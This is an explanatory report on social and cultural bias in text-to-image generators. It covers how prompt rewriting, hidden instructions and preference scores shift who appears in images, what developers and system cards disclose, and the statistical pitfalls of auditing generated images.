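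The study shows that these scores are biased and that optimising them can change who appears in an image. It did not test fine-tuning, in which the scores would change the generator's weights and affect every later image. Fine-tuning would probably cause a similar shift because it would reward the generator for the same features, but the size of the shift could be quite different. Lens, the generator described earlier, went through a related kind of tuning for visual quality, but these results don't show whether its rewards had the same biases.

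### Prompts that a language model rewrites

OpenAI used prompt rewriting in DALL·E 3 partly to make the people in its images more diverse, and warned that the rewriting could have biases of its own. Users of commercial systems usually can't turn prompt rewriting off.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied prompts rewritten by DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They took 280 English descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", added a place and translated them into a language spoken there, for 31 combinations of place and language.

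The rewritten prompts for the United States were the most similar to those that named no place. This comparison favours English-speaking countries, because the prompts without a place were also in English. The added words are clearer evidence of stereotyping. Whatever the topic, 77–96% of the rewritten prompts for Swiss and Nordic settings contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" or "chalet". Prompts about Egypt often gained pyramids and pharaohs.

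To test whether this text changes the images, the team gave original and rewritten prompts from GPT-Image-1.5 to two open generators that do no rewriting. The prompts covered Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rewritten prompts led to kangaroos in images of Australia, and to pubs and cobblestones in images of Britain. A score for narrow, repetitive content rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. India was a partial exception because the generators added bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts, though rewriting did add marigolds.

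The generator and its configuration stayed the same, so the rewritten text must have caused the difference. But GPT Image may respond differently to its own rewritten prompts, and the team could not run the model without them. The experiment also measured cultural objects and settings rather than the gender or race of the people.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different groups of people appeared in images from eight open models. Four of the models use a language model to process the prompt and come with a system prompt, a hidden instruction that tells the language model how to interpret the user's words. Each of the eight models generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts. A bias score of 0 meant that all groups appeared equally often, and 1 was the maximum skew.

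The models with a language model were more skewed on average, but they also differ from the others in training data and design. To isolate the hidden instruction, the team removed it from two of them:

| Model | Standard instruction | No instruction | Fairness instruction written for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |

Removing the instruction barely changed the average scores, and SANA's gender score got slightly worse, rising from 0.906 to 0.916. These results suggest that the standard hidden instructions cause little of the skew in the images, although Park and colleagues describe hidden instructions as an important route for bias. The last column shows that a different instruction can have a larger effect.

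The team also turned the language model's internal numbers back into text. The people described in that text matched those in the images 64% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rate expected by chance, which could be high if most of the images show the same group.

### Which steps apply to current generators

Companies reveal little about how the leading closed generators work, so the evidence for each step comes mostly from open or older models.

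| Step | Evidence that the step itself changes the images | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | Two models that differed only in the filtering | DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 |
| Text encoder | Indirect: associations in CLIP | All text-to-image models, though many newer ones use a language model instead of CLIP |
| Guidance | The same models at different settings | Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.2 |
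| Preference scores | The same generators before and after raising the score, without fine-tuning | Lens uses related tuning |
| Prompt rewriting | The same generators with original and rewritten prompts | Imagen 4, GPT-Image-1.5, Lens |

The evidence about recent closed systems is most direct for prompt rewriting, because OpenAI and Google let developers see the rewritten text. For the other steps, outsiders can only assume that closed generators resemble open ones. They don't know which pictures the companies filtered out, which preference scores they used, or whether or how strongly they apply guidance.

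The steps can also interact, so their effects can't simply be added together. If prompt rewriting adds a stereotyped detail, strong guidance may make it appear more consistently, and images that contain it may get higher preference scores. Testing the image network alone would miss the detail added by rewriting, and counting people in the finished images would not show which step was responsible. Researchers can also lose access to the rewritten prompts, as Urman and colleagues did with xAI's image generator, which they then had to leave out of their study.

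## What developers notice and what they miss

The largest companies know that their image generators are biased, though people sometimes blame biased images on developers' ignorance. OpenAI, for example, published an account of how its own content filter had made DALL·E 2 more biased. But a developer can know that image generators are biased in general without knowing who appears in the company's own training pictures. Someone who has studied those pictures may still miss a stereotype in a generated image, and someone who notices it may lack the time to fix it or have nothing to gain from trying. Raising awareness would help only the developers who didn't already know about the bias.

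### Awareness has grown faster than skills

Most of the evidence comes from asking developers about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI products. Up to 2022, many studies found developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. In newer studies, even developers with no formal responsibility for fairness can usually explain why it matters. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

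More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners often lacked the training to do this work well, even when it was part of their job. That count doesn't measure what share of practitioners lack training. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Others tried to prevent bias by deleting information about sex from their data, but this can fail. Image generators, for example, produce mostly male engineers even when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

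The review contains little about the companies behind the best-known image generators. Most of its studies concern systems that make predictions, and Deng and colleagues list generative AI and leading labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind as gaps in the research. A more recent interview study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), drew mostly on teams of 4 to 12 people. The evidence in the review is mainly about what developers say they do, because 106 of the 161 studies used interviews, while only three observed people in their workplace and two ran controlled experiments.

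### An experiment with better data, reminders and advice

A field experiment directly tested whether awareness reduces bias, though in predictions rather than images. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers each to write a program that predicts a person's maths score from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers did this as graded homework for a course at a large research university, and another 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and the researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with real scores. They also changed only the gender in some profiles to see whether the predictions changed.

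The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions. In Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered plan, the skewed training data was biased against women and matched stereotypes about who is good at maths.

| Training data | Help for the engineer | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed sample | None | Comparison group |
| Representative sample | None | Less bias |
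| Skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, but mainly because the predictions varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Skewed sample | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most didn't follow it and did worse than those who got only the reminder |

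The result for the reminder depends on the difference between bias and variance. The average squared error of a set of predictions has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose women who scored 260 get predictions that average 250, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and the standard deviation drops to 15, the error falls to 10² + 15² = 325. The predictions are more accurate overall but still average 10 points too low for these women.

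The researchers conclude that skewed training data caused most of the bias. Engineers with representative data also worked longer, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the data's benefit. Within each condition, the researchers randomly varied the incentives, planning to give students one of two pass marks for accuracy and one of two amounts of extra credit for the same improvement. Engineers with representative data responded more strongly to these incentives, perhaps because an extra hour of work achieved more. The four-page summary gives no effect sizes and no separate result for incentives when the data was skewed.

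The finding about technical advice is less certain than the others. The researchers assigned the advice at random, but they couldn't control who understood it. Engineers who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with and might have produced less biased programs anyway.

The experiment also tested whether bias comes from the engineers. Women, members of minorities and engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased programs. However, two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's improved accuracy. For two programs with equally large errors, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + ρ) ÷ 2, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by only 10% if the correlation is 0.8, but by 40% if it is 0.2. Averaging can't remove a bias that both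 programs share, and companies don't normally average the output of several image generators. The news site VentureBeat corrected the headline and text of its report on the experiment because it had misinterpreted the findings.

The experiment is good evidence that a reminder alone may do little about bias, even when engineers have a clear target and a reason to reach it. It can't show how large these effects would be for image generators. A request for a picture of an engineer has no correct gender in the way that a maths test has a correct score. Developers also can't easily replace billions of web pictures with a representative sample, and later steps can add more skew.

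### Recognising a particular stereotype

Familiar stereotypes may be easy to miss because they look like the expected result. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested a similar tendency in a coding task for applicants to research jobs at a large international economic organisation. They randomly varied whether a simple mistake led to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected. Developers may likewise check surprising images more closely than stereotypical ones, such as another male engineer, but the experiment didn't test this.

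People can mistake some stereotypes for accuracy. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that participants wanted the people in the images to "look" disabled, which sometimes led them to repeat stereotypes. These participants were users, but a developer who checks whether an image matches its prompt could make the same mistake.

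A team's findings also depend on what it measures. *INFELM* (2025), an evaluation designed for industrial use, concentrates on skin tone and demographic diversity. It found that most of the image generators it tested failed the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US hiring that flags any group whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. A generator that shows 44 women and 56 men would narrowly fail, because 44 is about 79% of 56. The rule doesn't measure how the images portray each group.

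Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* that gender and race have received increasing attention while disability remains underexplored. Software may help auditors look more widely. *Vipera* (2025) presents a tool that organises the contents of images in a diagram and uses a language model to suggest what else to check. Its designers compared it with three reduced versions in a study that included four expert auditors.

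Two careful teams can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in generative models, argues that bias persists mainly because of poor evaluation rather than a shortage of fixes, and that the same model can pass or fail depending on the test. For example, Stable Diffusion showed attorneys mostly as men in portraits but mostly as women at work. Poor evaluation can't be the whole explanation, though, because some teams find a problem but lack the means to fix it.

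### Where problems come to light

In the older studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers often found bias by chance or after a public complaint. In one study, companies had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than search for harmful bias. Since 2023, more developers have described regular fairness tests, and some companies now keep databases of problems that users report. Customer service staff and researchers who study how people use a product often pass this information on.

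Such feedback usually arrives after a team has settled the main features of a product, which can limit the options for fixing an image generator. Changing the instructions for prompt rewriting is much easier than collecting different pictures and retraining the generator. Many fairness tools are similarly limited because they examine a model's output and offer little help with choosing or labelling data.

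Developers also consult outsiders less than they would like. Experts are expensive and hard to schedule, and privacy rules can prevent a company from collecting the demographic information it needs to recruit people from particular groups. Workers who label training data may notice bias in their instructions but have no way to tell the developers. Some companies do more; Microsoft researchers, for example, worked with disabled people on how generators should depict them, as Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) describe in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*.

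Even a team that understands a problem may not get the time to solve it. More than 120 of the reviewed studies mention that companies gave fairness work lower priority than building and releasing products. Developers described small teams, deadlines set by others and resistance from managers when a fairness check would delay a launch. With little time, they made only superficial checks. Start-ups had even fewer resources. Managers became more supportive when customers asked for fairness work or regulation required it.

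### Datasheets and model cards

Developers may also not know what is in their training data, especially when they build on someone else's model, such as CLIP. Datasheets are meant to solve this problem by recording how a dataset was made. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, sets out the idea and lists questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and suitable uses. One question is whether the collection period matches the period in which the material was created. The answer would show whether a recent web crawl contains mostly old photographs.

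A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, limitations and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. A system card describes a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model.

These documents have become more common, and a few companies now judge some employees partly on the quality of their documentation. But practitioners told researchers that standards differ between teams, that the documents soon go out of date and that filling them in can become a formality. A completed card therefore doesn't prove that anyone examined the training pictures. Its value to an outside reader depends on whether it contains dates, counts and test results.

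### What current system cards disclose

OpenAI released its newest image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.6, in November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has a one-line summary of the model's system card, describing it as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The summary does not mention training data or the depiction of people, though the card itself may cover them. The table compares two earlier cards, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026).

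| | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | None given | Public internet, outside partners, users, and human trainers and researchers |
| Dates of the training material | None given | None given |
| Main safety test | Prompts designed to produce forbidden images | Prompts designed to produce forbidden images |
| Test of which groups appear, or in what roles | None reported | None reported |

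OpenAI's safety tests are designed to find forbidden content, such as hate, violence and sexual content, rather than bias. For Images 2.0 in its standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and its safeguards missed 27 of the forbidden ones. For the more detailed of the two Images 2.5 models, 1.09% of the test prompts led to a forbidden image that a user would have seen. An ordinary picture of a male engineer breaks no rule, so a test that judges each image separately can't detect a skew that appears only across many images, such as 100 pictures of engineers that all show men.

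OpenAI discussed who appears in its images in the system card for DALL·E 3, and it may have run other tests without publishing them. The lack of such a discussion in the two newer cards therefore doesn't show that the company is unaware of the issue, but outsiders can't use those cards to check for progress. OpenAI also reports that it filtered explicit material out of the training data for Images 2.5, but not whether this made women rarer, as happened with DALL·E 2.

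According to a press report, heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, the knowledge of Images 2.0 extends to December 2025. That is the latest date covered, not the typical age of the training pictures. Images 2.0 can also search the web for newer information before it generates an image. OpenAI's card contains no test of whether this search changes how people look in images generated from a simple prompt.

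Google's documents are harder to compare over time because the company has replaced its image models. It discontinued the Imagen series, including the Imagen 4 model in several of the studies described earlier. Google announced Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Bias tests and data descriptions for Imagen may not apply to Nano Banana 2.

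### Whether companies fix visible problems first

Magnani and Clindaniel argue that companies are quicker to correct obviously racist or sexist images than images based on outdated science. They state this as background to their study of Neanderthals and did not test it. The claim is plausible because developers have often learned of problems through public complaints, and few people would complain about a Neanderthal's inaccurate posture. OpenAI has also used prompt rewriting to diversify the people in DALL·E 3's images, which fits the argument.

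The Neanderthal images only partly fit the idea that developers correct social bias but miss outdated science, because they still had a gender skew as well as outdated science. The most typical image from the rewritten "expert" prompts had less body hair and a more accurate face than the others. This suggests that DALL·E 3 had learned some newer ideas but didn't use them by default, although one image per condition is weak evidence. If so, OpenAI could have improved the default images without collecting new training pictures. The images don't show whether the company knew about the problem and gave it low priority or never noticed it.

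Visible problems can also last a long time. For example, successive versions of Stable Diffusion have depicted engineers as nearly all male. Companies may respond to visible problems sooner than to less visible ones, but still not solve them.

A proper test would need a list of known errors of both kinds, such as all-male engineers and stooped Neanderthals, with the date each became public. Researchers could run the same prompts on successive versions of a generator and measure how long each error lasted. They would need to compare errors that are similarly hard to fix, because a company might balance the gender of engineers with one added instruction but need expert advice to correct a Neanderthal's skull.

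Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the type of error from the effect of publicity. Google acted quickly over Gemini's historically inaccurate images in 2024, after they drew wide criticism. If developers removed outdated science from images just as fast once it made headlines, publicity would explain the difference in speed better than a particular concern about race and gender. Companies withdraw old models, so researchers would have to save images from each version while it is still available.

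## How an audit of generated images works, and what audits have found

OpenAI's two system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain no count of the people in its images, so outsiders who want one have to generate the images and count for themselves. In such an output audit, the auditor:

1. chooses the prompts,
2. generates many images for each prompt,
3. labels the people in them,
4. picks a baseline,
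5. calculates the gap between the images and the baseline, and how uncertain that gap is, and
6. applies a pass mark.

Each step involves a choice that can turn a pass into a fail.

### Ten women in a hundred images

Suppose an auditor enters "a photo of an engineer" 100 times and 10 of the images show a woman. Another 100 draws of random noise would probably give a slightly different count, so the generator's long-run share of women may not be exactly 10%. One common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

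[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.10), n is the number of images (100) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share about 95% of the time.

The whole interval is below 50%, so women are underrepresented relative to equal shares. But it includes 16%, women's share of US engineers, so the generator might match the workforce exactly.

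If the pass mark were "within 5 points of the workforce", or 11% to 21%, a careful auditor would pass the generator only if the whole interval lay inside that range, and fail it only if the whole interval lay outside.

| Women in the images | 95% interval | Could the true share be 16%? | Within 5 points of 16%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 5.5–17.4% | Yes | Undecided |
| 100 of 1,000 | 8.3–12.0% | No | Undecided |
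| 500 of 5,000 | 9.2–10.9% | No | Fail |

An auditor who looks only at the observed share and ignores the interval will sometimes fail a perfect generator. If a generator shows women exactly half the time in the long run, the share of women in a batch of 100 images will still differ from 50% by more than 5 points in about 27% of audits.

### The wording of the prompt

The interval accounts only for variation from the random noise that the images start from. The wording of the prompt can change the results far more, as the attorney images from Seshadri and colleagues show. The last column shows whether the observed shares for version 1.4 fall within an invented pass range of 40% to 60% women.

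| Prompt | Women, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Women, version 1.5 | Version 1.4 within 10 points of equal shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of the face of an attorney | 42.8% | 50.8% | Yes |
| A portrait photo of an attorney | 9.4% | 11.7% | No, too few women |
| A photo of an attorney smiling | 43.1% | 44.3% | Yes |
| A photo of an attorney at work | 65.1% | 68.3% | No, too few men |
| Average of the four | 40.1% | 43.8% | Yes |

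With 500 images per prompt, chance typically moves these shares by no more than about 4 points, while changing "portrait" to "at work" moves them by 56. Two of the four prompts fail, but the average still passes because they fail in opposite directions. Auditors therefore have to specify whether a pass mark applies to each prompt or to the average.

Even swapping a word in the prompt for a near-synonym can change the result. Women made up 65% of the generated attorneys at work but 48% of the generated lawyers at work. For other jobs, the wording made almost no difference. All four prompts produced only women for nurses and nearly only men for programmers.

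*Beyond the Prompt*, a 2025 study, tested the effect of descriptive words by generating 100 images for each combination of five hospital jobs and five portrait descriptions. "Corporate" produced more men and "beautiful" more women. The effect was strong in FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but Qwen-Image's output barely changed.

Gupta and Brown recommend at least three to five phrasings per audit. They also report that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more sensitive to phrasing, based on a rise in the standard deviation between phrasings from an average of 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3 Medium. But they had only 20 images per phrasing for each job. With so few, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 9 points for a job whose images show 80% men and 11 points for an evenly split one, so much of the measured sensitivity could be noise.

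### Errors in the labels

Few auditors can label thousands of images by hand. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well software does it. They had two people label 6,000 images from three generators, then ran seven automatic methods on the same images. The two labellers couldn't assign a gender to about 12% of the images, because they showed nobody, several people or no visible face. Some of the methods assigned a gender to those images anyway.

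One method labeled images with CLIP and kept an image only if CLIP was at least 90% confident. The labels it kept were 98% correct, but it discarded 81% of the usable images. It overstated the bias of Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 by 27% and ranked it the second most biased of the three generators, when it was the least biased.

Part of the reason may lie in the score, which averages this quantity over all prompts:

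|men − women| ÷ (men + women)

Chance imbalances can only raise this score. A perfectly even generator would score about 0.18 on average with 20 images per prompt and 0.38 with four, roughly the number the strict filter left. Seshadri and colleagues used the same 90% rule but started with 500 images per prompt, so small counts should have affected their results much less.

All seven methods also misread women more often than men. FairFace, one of the better ones, correctly labelled 98.7% of the men and 88.3% of the women. If p is the true share of women, the share it reports is:

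reported share = 0.883 × p + 0.013 × (1 − p)

If half the people pictured were women, FairFace would classify about 45% as women. If 10% were women, it would classify 10% as women, because the few men it mislabels as women would offset the women it mislabels as men. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the result by solving the formula for p. Racial labels are harder to correct because people often disagree about them too.

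Mislabelling may explain a conflict between two audits of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the images that Seshadri and colleagues kept, every nurse was labelled female for all four prompts, while Gupta and Brown's software labelled only 65% of nurses as female. For teachers, Seshadri and colleagues found 58–87% women, and Gupta and Brown found roughly 20%. The audits used different prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large. Gupta and Brown also used a setting that labels an image even if the software finds no face in it. If the software often mistook women for men, it would have inflated one of their main findings, that men appear in 57.6% of the images for ten traditionally female jobs. They checked 50 images and found only two errors, but 50 images spread over 20 jobs and several generators are too few to show whether the software often made this mistake.

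### Equal shares or matching shares

An auditor's choice of target can reverse the direction of the gap, so a developer who closes the gap for one target can widen it for another. Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed women in 56% of its portrait photos of teachers. That is 6 points above an equal share but 18 points below women's actual share of US teachers, which Gupta and Brown put at 74%.

Equal shares are easy to apply because the auditor needs no statistics and can use the same target in every country, even for prompts such as "an attractive person". They also keep a generator from perpetuating existing inequality. If only 16% of pictured engineers are women, the pictures may reinforce the expectation that engineers are men.

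On the other hand, equal shares can misinform a viewer who wants to know who does a job today. Smith and colleagues object that this target ignores base rates, the real-world shares. They add that a generator can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group badly. For race, the target also depends on how many categories the auditor uses. Each group's equal share is 25% with four categories and about 14% with seven.

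A target that matches real-world shares is accurate, which matters for a news illustration or a textbook. The main objection is that it treats today's distribution as the right one. It also requires the auditor to choose a country, a year and a job category. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to combine US janitors, 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeepers, 89% of whom are women, and settled on 46%. A generator that showed 40% women would be 11 points above the first figure, 49 below the second and 6 below the combined one. The Stable Diffusion versions they tested showed only 8–20% women, below all three figures.

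A third possible target is equal quality, meaning that a generator follows prompts equally well and draws equally good images for every group. Testing for this can reveal problems that a count misses, but Smith and colleagues note that most studies of this kind assume the right gap between groups is zero and allow no margin for noise.

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating any of these targets as self-evident and should explain the drawbacks of the one they choose. That seems right, and it is also a reason not to use one target for every prompt, since a recruitment poster and a chart of the current workforce have different purposes.

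### Why most audits cannot say pass or fail

A standard needs a limit as well as a target. Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", in which researchers name an ideal and measure the distance from it, from "threshold fairness", in which they also state how much distance is acceptable. Most of the work they reviewed either describes a skew without naming an ideal or names an ideal without setting a limit. Gupta and Brown, for instance, can report how far the generated scientists differ from the workforce, but have no rule for whether a gap of 5 points would have been acceptable.

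Auditors need only a target to explore a problem or compare generators, but they need a threshold to judge a claim that a generator is fair or that a repair has worked. Without one, a developer can present any reduction in the gap as success. Smith and colleagues want auditors to set the threshold in advance and to allow for sampling error, variation between prompts and mistakes in the labels.

*INFELM*, which applies the four-fifths rule, is one of the few clear examples found of a threshold. The generator with 10 women among 100 engineers would fail that rule badly, because women appear only 11% as often as men. The same 100 images are consistent with a generator that matches the workforce perfectly, so a threshold is a clear test only of the target it was set for.

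A test of statistical significance can't replace a threshold for acceptable skew. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) covers 50 images for each of 30 professions from each of four generators. In more than 110 of the 120 combinations, the split between men and women differed significantly from equal shares. Chance would produce about six, so the skew is real. But significance depends on both the number of images and the size of the skew. With 50 images, a split has to be roughly 18 to 32 to count as significant. With 10,000, even 51% to 49% would, although hardly anyone would call that generator unfair.

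### The first audits

The best-known early audits date from 2023 and covered generators that newer ones have since replaced. Bianchi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. Gupta and Brown summarise the results as showing that prompts about jobs gave images closer to historical stereotypes than to the current workforce. The stereotypes persisted even when the researchers asked for the opposite, according to Seshadri and colleagues.

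In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues examined generated images of people in about 150 occupations and found that men and White people dominated. They also developed a way to compare sets of images without assigning a gender or race to each person, which avoids some of the labelling problems but makes the results harder to check against workforce figures.

Naik and Nushi compared generated images for 43 occupations with US workforce statistics. According to Smith and colleagues, only 8 of the 43 came within 5 points of those statistics. The survey lists this study in one place as having only a target and in another as an example of a threshold. The confusion is understandable, because a 5-point band can be either a limit that a generator must meet or just a way to describe the results.

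Journalists ran audits too. Lyu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg analysis in which women made up about 3% of the judges in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 34% of judges in the United States.

### Two million images of everyday life

Most of these early audits focused on jobs. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to daily life. It used 3,217 prompts, of which 1,405 described activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Each prompt had five gender-neutral versions, beginning with phrases such as "a person", "someone" or "a friend". The team generated 40 images per version with each of five open models: two versions of FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the Medium and Large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

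The researchers started with about 3.2 million images and removed those without a recognisable man or woman and those that showed both, which left 2,293,295. They gave the labelling software only a cropped picture of each person, so that a kitchen or garage in the background would be less likely to influence the label. The software mislabelled one of 229 photographs that people had already labelled.

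| Theme of the prompts | Women in the images |
|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Washing dishes | 66% |
| Job interviews | 41% |
| Ordinary work | 34% |
| Making money | 24% |
| Computer gaming | 9% |
| Car maintenance | 8% |

Gender skew was most extreme for occupations, where women were 96% of the people shown in nursing jobs and 1% of those in construction. It was mildest for objects, where women were about 40% of the people shown for a typical prompt. An audit limited to jobs therefore overstates how skewed a generator's images are in general, and it misses the skew in housework and leisure.

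Nobody publishes statistics like those for the workforce on most of these activities, so equal shares of men and women are often the only practical baseline. Girrbach and colleagues compared some results with research on how people spend their time. Men do mow lawns more often than women, for example, but the idea that nearly all gamers are men is more stereotype than fact. For occupations, they write of "amplification" but compare the images with the workforce, so they measured the gap between the images and the real workforce.

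Removing images that showed both men and women could also have exaggerated some results. If a prompt about a birthday party usually produced mixed groups, its result would reflect only the remaining images. The team reduced this risk by excluding any prompt with fewer than 100 of its 200 images left.

### Photos, storyboards and comics

All these audits used standalone images. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, tested whether generators behave differently when the images tell a story. They used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, that describe two people without revealing which of them has a certain trait or suffers a certain outcome. In one, a truck driver and an optometrist are asked for help, and one of them turns out to be incompetent. The researchers had each generator produce a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel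 comic for every prompt.

The team tested four proprietary models: OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2, and Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. One author judged whether each image followed the stereotype, reversed it or was neutral. In a trial on 390 images, the authors' judgements agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98.

On average, 25.9% of the photos followed the stereotype. The share was 9.6 points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. It was also an average of 7.2 points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones. The table also shows the share of neutral images, averaged from the team's results for each model and language, and the remaining share, which reversed the stereotype.

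| Format | Followed the stereotype | Reversed it | Neutral | Stereotyped share of the images that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 25.9% | 11.6% | 62.5% | 69% |
| Storyboard | 35.5% | 26.7% | 37.8% | 57% |
| Comic | 44.1% | 37.6% | 18.3% | 54% |

A photo can show two people standing side by side, but a comic usually has to show which of them fails. The generated comics showed one person failing much more often than the photos did, and when they did, the choice matched the stereotype 54% of the time (last column), only slightly more often than chance. About 460 comics made such a choice, so the margin of error is roughly 5 points. The comics therefore contain more stereotypes, but the models' bias toward the stereotype was stronger in the photos. The 44.1% is the relevant figure for what readers see, and the 54% is the relevant figure for the model's bias.

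The stories also gave different reasons for failure depending on the character's job, which neither figure measures. The panels showed the truck driver failing to help because of confusion or incompetence, while the optometrist failed because of a busy schedule. Some comics disclaimed a stereotype in the narration but still relied on it in the drawings.

The team also tested two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, and judged 93.6% of their images neutral. This was mostly because the models didn't follow the prompts well enough to show what happened. An auditor who looked only at the share of stereotyped images would rank the two least capable models as the fairest.

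### Two scores that need care

In *ContextBias*, Kolli and colleagues tested whether stereotypes weaken when people appear away from work, with prompts that named no setting as the baseline. A language model recorded up to 30 features of each of the 66,240 images, such as gender, clothing, tools and lighting. The team then measured how concentrated each feature was:

bias intensity = 1 − H ÷ log k

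H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the images are spread over the possible labels, and k is the number of labels. The score is 0 if all labels are equally common and 1 if only one appears. With two gender labels, a set of 100 images showing 10 women and 90 men would score 0.53.

Unrelated settings raised the average score from 0.452 to 0.499 when the team pooled all occupations, but lowered it from 0.724 to 0.694 when they scored each occupation separately and averaged the results. The two methods can give very different scores. For example, if every dancer were a woman and every carpenter a man, each job would score 1 for gender, but the two pooled would score 0. Kolli and colleagues conclude that unrelated settings move different jobs towards a shared default look without making any single job more uniform.

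For some jobs, gender hardly changed. At least 97% of carpenters were male in every generator's images, and 99% of nurses were female, whether the prompt named a related setting, an unrelated one or none. The team chose these examples because their gender skew persisted, so they don't represent all 92 jobs. The score measures concentration, not harm, so a welder's gloves raise it just as a stereotype would.

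The other score comes from *BiasIG*, a benchmark of 47,040 prompts. Its makers ran eight open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Σ. For prompts that don't mention sex, race or age, they compared the images with US workforce figures for occupations and world population figures for everything else. They describe these baselines as practical stand-ins and not as universal targets. The score for each feature is:

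score = 100 × ½ × (cosine similarity + 1)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the shares in the images match the baseline exactly. The eight models scored between 82.4 and 89.3. These scores are useful for ranking the models but are a poor measure of how fair any of them is, because the score stays high even for extreme results. Shares can't be negative, so the score can never fall below 50. Against an even split, a generator that showed only men would score 85, and one that showed 10% women would score 89.

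When prompted for "an attractive person", the five models with published figures showed White people in 79–100% of images and young people in at least 99%. Other prompts in the benchmark state who should appear, so the images are judged against the prompt itself. The models could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife, but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a White wife.

Stable Diffusion XL scored 89.3, while three faster versions, trained to generate images in fewer steps, scored between 85.8 and 87.8. *BiasIG* concludes that this kind of compression makes bias worse, but other results suggest that it doesn't always. In the study of everyday life, FLUX.1 Schnell, which needs only four steps, was among the less skewed models for household chores.

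### Whether newer generators do better

Gupta and Brown's audit is the clearest comparison of successive versions, because they used the same prompts, settings and labelling software for all four. Across all 8,000 images, the software labelled 76.4% of the people as men.

| Stable Diffusion version | Men in the images | Women's share compared with the US workforce | Average distance from equal shares |
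|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points lower | 28.9 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points lower | 31.5 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points lower | 32.5 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points lower | 29.1 points |

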